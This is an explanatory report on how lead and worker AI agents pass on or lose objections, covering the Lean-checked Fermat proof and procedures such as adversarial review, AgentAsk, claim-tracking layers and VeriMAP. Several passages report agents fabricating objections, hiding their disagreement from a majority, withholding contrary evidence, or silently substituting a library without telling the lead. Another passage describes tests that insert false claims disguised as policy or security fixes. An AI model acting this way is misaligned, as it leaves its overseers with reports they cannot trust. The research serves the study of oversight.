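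Communication may add little even when work divides well. Anthropic's August report also describes 45 Mythos Preview agents that searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They had identical prompts and a shared forum, and a separate arbiter agent judged their findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter of the tokens. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the code where the independent agents had been told to look. Within that code, both groups found about the same number of flaws per token.

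### Whether the goal has a clear test

Lean can check whether each of the 60 statements has been proved, so a helper can tell whether it has finished without asking the lead. No comparable test exists for whether a game is fun or easy to learn. An automatic test could confirm that the page loads and the buttons respond, but an unplayable game might still pass. One of the prompts called for play testers, but those were also agents, and the games still didn't run at a speed people could follow.

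Carlini warns that the test has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke old ones until Carlini added stricter automatic checks. Those checks could run on every change, whereas a person would have to play a game for some time to notice it had become worse.

The proof was also an unusually safe goal because mathematicians already knew an approach that worked. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the September result but a great deal about what formalization can now do. A lead working on an open problem could commit its whole team to an approach that fails.

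### What the proof checker catches

If the lead assigns a false lemma, the helpers cannot write a valid proof of it, however much they defer to the lead, so the lemma never becomes part of the finished proof. Lean checks a step the same way whichever agent ordered it, whereas in the clinical pipeline an agent's standing was enough to get a wrong treatment accepted.

The final result also doesn't depend on how well the lead split the problem. Chen and colleagues use this argument to justify letting agents invent intermediate lemmas that no person reviews. A poor choice of lemmas can delay the proof, but it can't make a false theorem pass.

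The checker itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made two ways of evaluating the same expression give different answers. Anything can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a first fix within about three hours of the report and finished the repair five days later.

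Anthropic had the September proof checked in several ways. Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, assuming that the statements the proof relied on were true, so the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. A separately written version of Lean's kernel also accepted the proof, which makes it much less likely that the result depends on a bug in one program.

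### What it misses

A false lemma can still waste a lot of work. If the lead in the 1,000-agent team had made 200 helpers spend three hours trying to prove one, they would have used 600 of the run's 28,700 agent-hours, or about 2%, and roughly $1,700 of output at the list price. Lean would have rejected every attempt without showing whether the lemma was false or just difficult.

A helper can settle the question by proving the lemma false. Prove2Me accepts such disproofs and checks them just as it checks proofs. This is a strong form of dissent because the lead doesn't have to trust the helper's judgment. But someone first has to suspect the lemma is false and find a disproof.

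In the September project, agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case worked. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof. Lean would have kept the lemma out of the result anyway, but the counterexample saved the effort of trying to prove it. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they can't show how often reviewers missed a false statement.

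The agents' estimates of difficulty had no external check. In their shared plan on the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated that the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. One agent estimated that a lemma would take "days", but the lemma as stated depended on a result for which the project's estimate was months. A lead that assigns helpers based on such estimates could easily put too many on one part and too few on another.

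Lean also accepts duplicated work. In the September proof, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files match a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. But the agents used 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 main theorems they proved, leaving only about 3% unused. The 3% excludes attempts that never produced a proof.

The most serious gap is that a valid proof may prove the wrong thing. If a lead left the word "positive" out of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and no helper could prove it. If the lead instead required n to be both greater and less than 2, no such n would exist and the proof would be trivial. Lean therefore stops mistakes that make a statement false, but not those that make it trivially true. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements faithfully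 expressed the intended claim.

Prove2Me's remedy is to have people check the goal, the definitions and the main milestones. An auditor agent first translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source, so it can't fill in what the statement was meant to say. A person then compares the translation with the source.

The lead in the November run could not make this kind of mistake about the goal, because Anthropic supplied all 60 statements and their definitions. Most leads have to work out what the user wants before assigning work. The CEO of a game team had to decide what a good game would be, and its workers had no program that could check whether that decision was a bad one.

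## Ways to keep workers' objections from being lost

Workers sometimes discover a mistake in the lead's plan that is easy to check. Suppose the lead plans a program that uses a particular software library to read old map files. The worker assigned to this part tries to install the library and finds that it no longer exists. The worker may report this clearly, mention it at the end of a long report, or switch to another library without telling the lead. Even if the worker reports the problem, the lead may overlook the report, or read it and keep the plan.

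Researchers have tested four procedures that could help a worker's objection reach the final answer: a review of the plan, a question asked when one agent hands work to another, a check on the claims inside messages, and a test attached to each subtask. The experiments measured whether results improved or whether a false claim survived. None planted a true objection and counted how often it reached the final answer, so they offer only indirect evidence that these procedures preserve objections.

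### Agreement before the work continues

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, describe a procedure for a lead agent that writes code with the help of two subagents:

1. The lead writes a plan that covers the cause of the problem, the proposed fix, the alternatives it ruled out and the risks.
2. A reviewer examines the plan and lists its flaws.
3. A critic with the same material examines the review, looking for flaws that the reviewer invented or missed.
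4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer answers, and the two continue until they agree on one review. The lead cannot change the plan in the meantime.
5. The lead revises the plan, and a new review begins. The plan passes only when the reviewer finds no flaws at the first attempt and the critic agrees at once.
6. The lead writes the code, which goes through the same process before the lead commits it.

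The design requires all three agents to agree before work proceeds. In the largest test, however, the reviewer and critic could exchange at most five rounds, and the plan and the code could each be reviewed at most twice. A run could therefore move on with a disagreement unresolved.

The reviewer could discover that the library is missing in step 2, before the lead has written any code, but only by looking it up or trying to install it. A reviewer that relies on memory may only have information about the library from when the model was trained, and the critic runs on the same model. The code review is another chance to catch the problem, because the program will fail as soon as an agent runs it.

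Qiu and Gill compared several kinds of review, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all agents. In one, MARS, three reviewers work without seeing one another's reviews, and a meta-reviewer then decides. The right-hand column shows how well the agents' comments on 100 real pull requests matched those of human reviewers. The score combines the share of human comments that the agents found with the share of agent comments that matched a human one.

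| Method | Short programs solved (of 105) | GitHub issues solved (of 500) | Match with human reviews (0 to 1) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent, no review | 77% | 71.6% | not tested |
| One reviewer | 77% | not tested | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 75% | not tested | 0.503 |
| MARS | 82% | 72.6% | 0.501 |
| Adversarial Review | 87% | 75.2% | 0.457 |
| Adversarial Review with new rules for objections | not tested | not tested | 0.533 |

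The procedure solved 18 more of the GitHub issues than a single agent did. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

One of those issues shows how an objection can correct a mistake. Clearing a chart in Matplotlib also erased the settings for its labels. The single agent and MARS both wrote patches that restored the settings afterwards, and both patches failed the hidden tests. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic objected, and the lead removed the reset that had erased the settings, producing a patch that passed.

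On the pull requests, the original procedure did worse than a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug in it. The reviewer dismissed the point without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. MARS, whose reviewers never have to agree with one another, caught the bug.

Qiu and Gill then changed the rules for objections. The critic must now agree, cite code that contradicts the reviewer, or raise a concern that it cannot yet support. If it raises such a concern about a suspected bug, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the bug instead of just dropping it from the review. The match with human reviews rose from 0.457 to 0.533. Because Qiu and Gill found the weakness and tested the fix on the same 100 pull requests, the gain may be smaller on new ones.

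The new rules would help less with the missing library, because the evidence that it is missing is a failed installation, which does not appear in the proposed code. A reviewer could cite the line that loads the library and still be wrong about whether the library exists.

### A question at the handoff

Reviewing a plan cannot catch a problem that a worker discovers later and leaves out of its report. AgentAsk, a small model built by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), reads each message passed between two agents and can send one of them a short question before the work continues. It uses the request or subgoal, the message and the two agents' recent exchange to decide whether to send a question, which agent to send it to, and what to ask.

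The questions address four types of error, which annotators identified in 824 logs.

| Type | What goes wrong | Share of errors in the logs | Settled by one question |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Signal corruption | A wrong fact or damaged result passes as correct | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Data gap | The message omits a necessary detail | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | Two agents use a name for different things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
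| Capability gap | The task goes to an agent that lacks the skill | 6.8% | 49.5% |

An error counts as settled if AgentAsk does not ask again, but the reply could still be false. Lin and colleagues also trained the model towards this result. They first taught it to imitate a stronger model's questions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded questions needing no follow-up, penalised frequent questions, and rewarded correct final answers from the team.

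Adding AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems whose agents ran on GPT-4o mini raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points on five sets of mathematics, general-knowledge and programming tasks. With GPT-5 asking AgentAsk's questions, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points. Some of that gain could come from hints, since a question from a much stronger model may reveal where the mistake is.

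In the library example, AgentAsk could catch the problem at two points. When the lead sends its instruction, AgentAsk could ask whether the library is still available. But if it asks the lead, the lead may confidently say yes from memory, and AgentAsk may accept that answer. When the worker reports that the map reader is finished, AgentAsk could ask which library it uses, and the worker's reply would reveal the substitution. However, a report that looks complete would probably not prompt a question. Even if the finding reaches the lead, AgentAsk cannot make the lead change the plan.

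A clarifying question may be most useful when the lead has changed the task without noticing. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a user asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, the lead, told a worker to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The worker correctly answered 2015. It had no reason to object, because the instruction was clear and the answer was easy to find. A clarifying agent that saw both the user's request and the instruction could have asked the lead whether it meant the book or the song.

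### Checking claims before they travel on

Xie and colleagues, who modelled how a false claim spreads from a lead, also built a software layer that intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims, records where each came from, and compares it with claims it has already confirmed. It then sorts them by colour:

- Green claims follow from confirmed ones and pass to the next agent.
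- Red claims contradict confirmed ones. The layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.
- Yellow claims do neither. The cheapest mode passes them on with a warning, the balanced mode checks those from influential agents such as a lead, and the strict mode checks them all.

The checks use a prepared knowledge base and GPT-4o mini. After a fixed number of rewrites, the layer drops any claims still marked red and passes on the yellow ones with a stronger warning.

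To test the layer, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into each run, either stated plainly, disguised as company policy, or disguised as an urgent security fix. The table shows the share of final results free of the claim, averaged over the three kinds of insertion.

| Mode | Chain (MetaGPT) | Shared conversation (AutoGen) | Lead and workers (LangGraph) | All three |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
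| Cheapest | 93.6% | 98.3% | 76.4% | 89% |
| Balanced | 95.3% | 97.2% | 86.1% | 93% |
| Strict | 98.3% | 99.7% | 84.7% | 94% |

Xie and colleagues report that the layer keeps false claims out of the final result in at least 89% of runs, but that figure is the cheapest mode's average across all three frameworks. The hierarchy was the least protected of the three in every mode. When the false claim looked like company policy, the cheapest mode kept it out of only 58.3% of the hierarchy's results.

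Detecting a false claim was not enough to stop it. In a separate comparison, 2.2% of results were free of the claim without any protection, compared with 3.1% when the layer ran its checks but could not block or return messages. Similarly, agents in the Magentic-One runs often noticed a mistake without removing it.

In balanced or strict mode, the layer would check the lead's claim that the library is available. With current information, it could find that the library is missing and send the instruction back before it reached any worker. With outdated information in the knowledge base, the layer could wrongly confirm the claim. The worker's true report would then contradict a confirmed claim, so the layer would return the report for a rewrite and eventually delete the objection. In the cheapest mode, the lead's claim would remain unconfirmed, so the worker's report would probably get through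 with a warning attached.

The tests don't show how large this risk is, because Xie and colleagues counted surviving false claims and unusable results but not true claims that the layer blocked.

### A test attached to each subtask

A worker does not have to persuade the lead if a failed test can trigger a new plan. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, built such a system, VeriMAP, in which the lead writes the tests along with the plan:

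1. The lead divides the task into subtasks and names the inputs and outputs of each.
2. It writes tests for each subtask. Some are short Python programs, and others are written criteria for a model to apply.
3. A worker does the subtask, and a verifier runs the tests. A single failed test fails the subtask.
4. The worker makes up to three attempts, with the error messages from earlier ones.
5. If all three fail, the lead receives the record and writes a new plan. The system stops after five rounds of planning.

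If a test runs the map reader on a sample file, the missing library causes an error in step 3, even if the worker doesn't mention it. After three failures, that error reaches the lead. The procedure can still fail if the test only checks the output's format, because a worker could produce a correctly formatted result without reading the file. If the test checks for the missing library by name, a good substitute will fail. The lead might also respond to the error by asking for another version of the same library.

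Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the lead and the cheaper GPT-4o mini for the workers. They compared VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with a team whose verifier judged each result against the worker's instruction. The right-hand column is their rate of false passes divided by VeriMAP's share of wrong final results.

| Task | Single agent | Team with general verifier | VeriMAP | VeriMAP's wrong results that had passed |
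| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Questions across several documents | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 97% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 35% |
| Harder programs (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 39% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 94% |

The figures in the right-hand column are high partly because VeriMAP keeps trying until the tests pass, so the errors that remain are mostly those the tests missed. The figures still matter to users, because on mathematics and document questions a pass is little evidence that a doubtful answer is right. The tests for programs caught more of the remaining errors but were also too strict, failing more than half of the correct programs on BigCodeBench-Hard.

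A good test can catch an error that a general verifier misses. On one olympiad problem, a worker gave two answers, 2 and −2, and a general verifier accepted both. VeriMAP's lead had written a Python test that substituted each answer into the original equation, and −2 failed. The worker then corrected its answer.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that VeriMAP depends on its lead. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the lead, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the document questions, compared with 84.4% for the same model working alone. If the lead misread the request, the error would also carry over into its tests. For *The Night We Met*, a test for the song's release year would have accepted 2015. VeriMAP's workers do not see the original task, so they could not have spotted the mix-up either.

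### Minority findings and routes past the lead

An objection that reaches the lead can still be lost when the lead combines the workers' answers, and some prompts make this likely. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) lists five prompts for its deciding agent. All five call for a single conclusion, and none calls for a record of disagreement.

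A lead that reads the reasoning behind each answer can recover some correct minority answers that a majority vote would miss. In *PoTRE* (2026), an agent that combined several answers and their reasoning chose the correct minority answer in 22% to 41% of the cases where one existed, depending on the model.

Siding with minorities more often would be a poor general rule for a lead agent. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studied debates among three agents, which split two to one on 39.1% of questions. The lone agent was right in only 25.5% of those splits. A small classifier trained on features of the debates overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. These figures imply that it recovered only about a fifth of the correct minority answers. When a language model judged the splits instead, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

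Neither experiment required the lead to report findings it had rejected. Such a rule would let the lead disagree with an objection without dropping it. The closest evidence comes from RI-Bench, where prompts that listed the committee chair's duties led the chair to keep more of the limitations that witnesses had raised.

Letting workers take objections past the lead also hasn't been tested directly. The full written version of Adversarial Review sends a dispute to the user after seven rounds without agreement, but in the run on GitHub issues, the exchange stopped after five rounds and there was no user to ask. The rule also covers only disputes between the reviewer and the critic, so it would not help a worker whose objection the lead had ignored.

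Collecting judgments before anyone can influence them has better support. MARS does this by keeping its reviewers separate until the meta-reviewer reads their work, but it solved only five more GitHub issues than a single agent. Ni and Zou also found that how readily agents joined a majority depended on what they could see of their own earlier answers.

In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), every agent states how probable it considers each answer before each turn of a discussion. A controller then decides what the discussion needs. It calls on the agent that disagrees most with the group when the leading view needs to be challenged or clarified, and on the agent that has spoken least when the discussion needs new evidence. A worker that knew the library was gone would rate the plan's chances much lower than the others did, so the controller could ask it to explain.

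Babu and colleagues tested this method on 12 models, using tasks in which each agent held different facts. Groups using the method made more accurate decisions than groups that spoke in a fixed order or without structure. They sometimes did better than agents that had all the facts from the start. The method also has a statistical guarantee, but it covers only how well the controller's next step scores on a formula for a healthy discussion, not whether the final answer is right. The guarantee requires a lot of computation because the controller has to try out every possible step before it takes one. With four agents and four kinds of step, this takes at least 20 model calls per turn.

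### Delay, tokens and empty objections

All these procedures make every run slower or more expensive, including the many runs in which the lead agent is right.

| Procedure | Cost in its tests |
| :- | :- |
| Adversarial Review | About 4.5 times the tokens of a single agent |
| AgentAsk | 3% to 10% more spending and 3% to 19% more time |
| Message-tracking layer | About 21,000 to 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with about 7,000 per unprotected run |
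| VeriMAP | Roughly a tenth of a cent more per task |

On the GitHub issues, Adversarial Review used the equivalent of about 97 extra single-agent attempts for each additional issue it solved (3.5 × 500 / 18). That could be worthwhile for a critical repair but hardly for routine work. Qiu and Gill suggest calling the reviewers only when the lead is uncertain or the change affects high-risk code. The first condition would miss cases where the lead is confidently wrong about a library.

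Whether the message-tracking layer is worth its extra tokens depends on how common false claims are. If unprotected runs nearly always adopt a false claim they receive, and the layer never spoils a sound run, the mode that uses the fewest tokens saves tokens per good result only when at least about 70% of runs contain such a claim. Below that rate, the layer is worth using only if a wrong result would do enough damage to justify the extra tokens. The balanced mode, which concentrates its checks on influential agents, used about half as many tokens as the strict mode and protected results almost as well.

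Procedures that require criticism can also lead agents to object only because they have to. In one of Qiu and Gill's cases, the reviewer listed one real bug and two or three vague worries. The critic endorsed them all and added another, and the judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another case, the task was to add one option to a table-writing tool. During the plan review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function. The critic did not object that this was outside the task, so the lead changed that part too. Its patch failed, while a single agent's smaller patch passed. The tests of mistaken critics also showed that an agent may act on a bad objection as readily as on a good one.

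One remedy is to demand evidence, as the new rules in Adversarial Review do. Another is to penalize objections. When Lin and colleagues removed the penalty for frequent questions from AgentAsk's training, accuracy on one set of programming tasks fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, and the extra running time rose from 3% to 18%.

### When agreement rewards giving in

A rule that ends the discussion as soon as the agents agree makes giving in the quickest way to finish. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, use a mathematical model to work out when this prevents a group from correcting itself. It has three main quantities:

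- c is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the probability that such an agent also adopts that answer privately.
- γ is the net rate at which agents that see dissent move from the wrong answer to the right one.

When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the small correct minority by about

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows only if this factor exceeds 1, which means that c must be below

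c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the group can recover if agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If a rises to 0.9, the limit drops to 40%. If agents never adopt the majority's answer privately, the limit is 100%, because they keep their own views and can voice them later.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated how often agents hide disagreement, testing nine models by asking each agent for a public answer and a private one. Agents hid their disagreement less often when instructed to answer honestly and more often when instructed to value cohesion. Discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit.

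Models that reason before they answer hid less disagreement, but they privately adopted the majority's view so often that they stayed above the limit under every instruction. Turning their reasoning off made discussion more useful. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state their own answers, only GPT-4o mini's groups benefited. Agents using the other three models tested this way were mostly stating their own answers already.

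These groups had no lead, and their agents could share only an answer and one clue per turn, so the rates may differ in a hierarchy. But the result suggests that a worker needs more than permission to disagree, because it may have abandoned its own opinion by the time the lead asks for it. The reasoning models also tended to share evidence that supported their answers and withhold contrary evidence. A lead could guard against this by asking workers for the evidence itself. In the missing library example, the worker would have to attach the output of the failed installation whether or not it thought the plan was sound.
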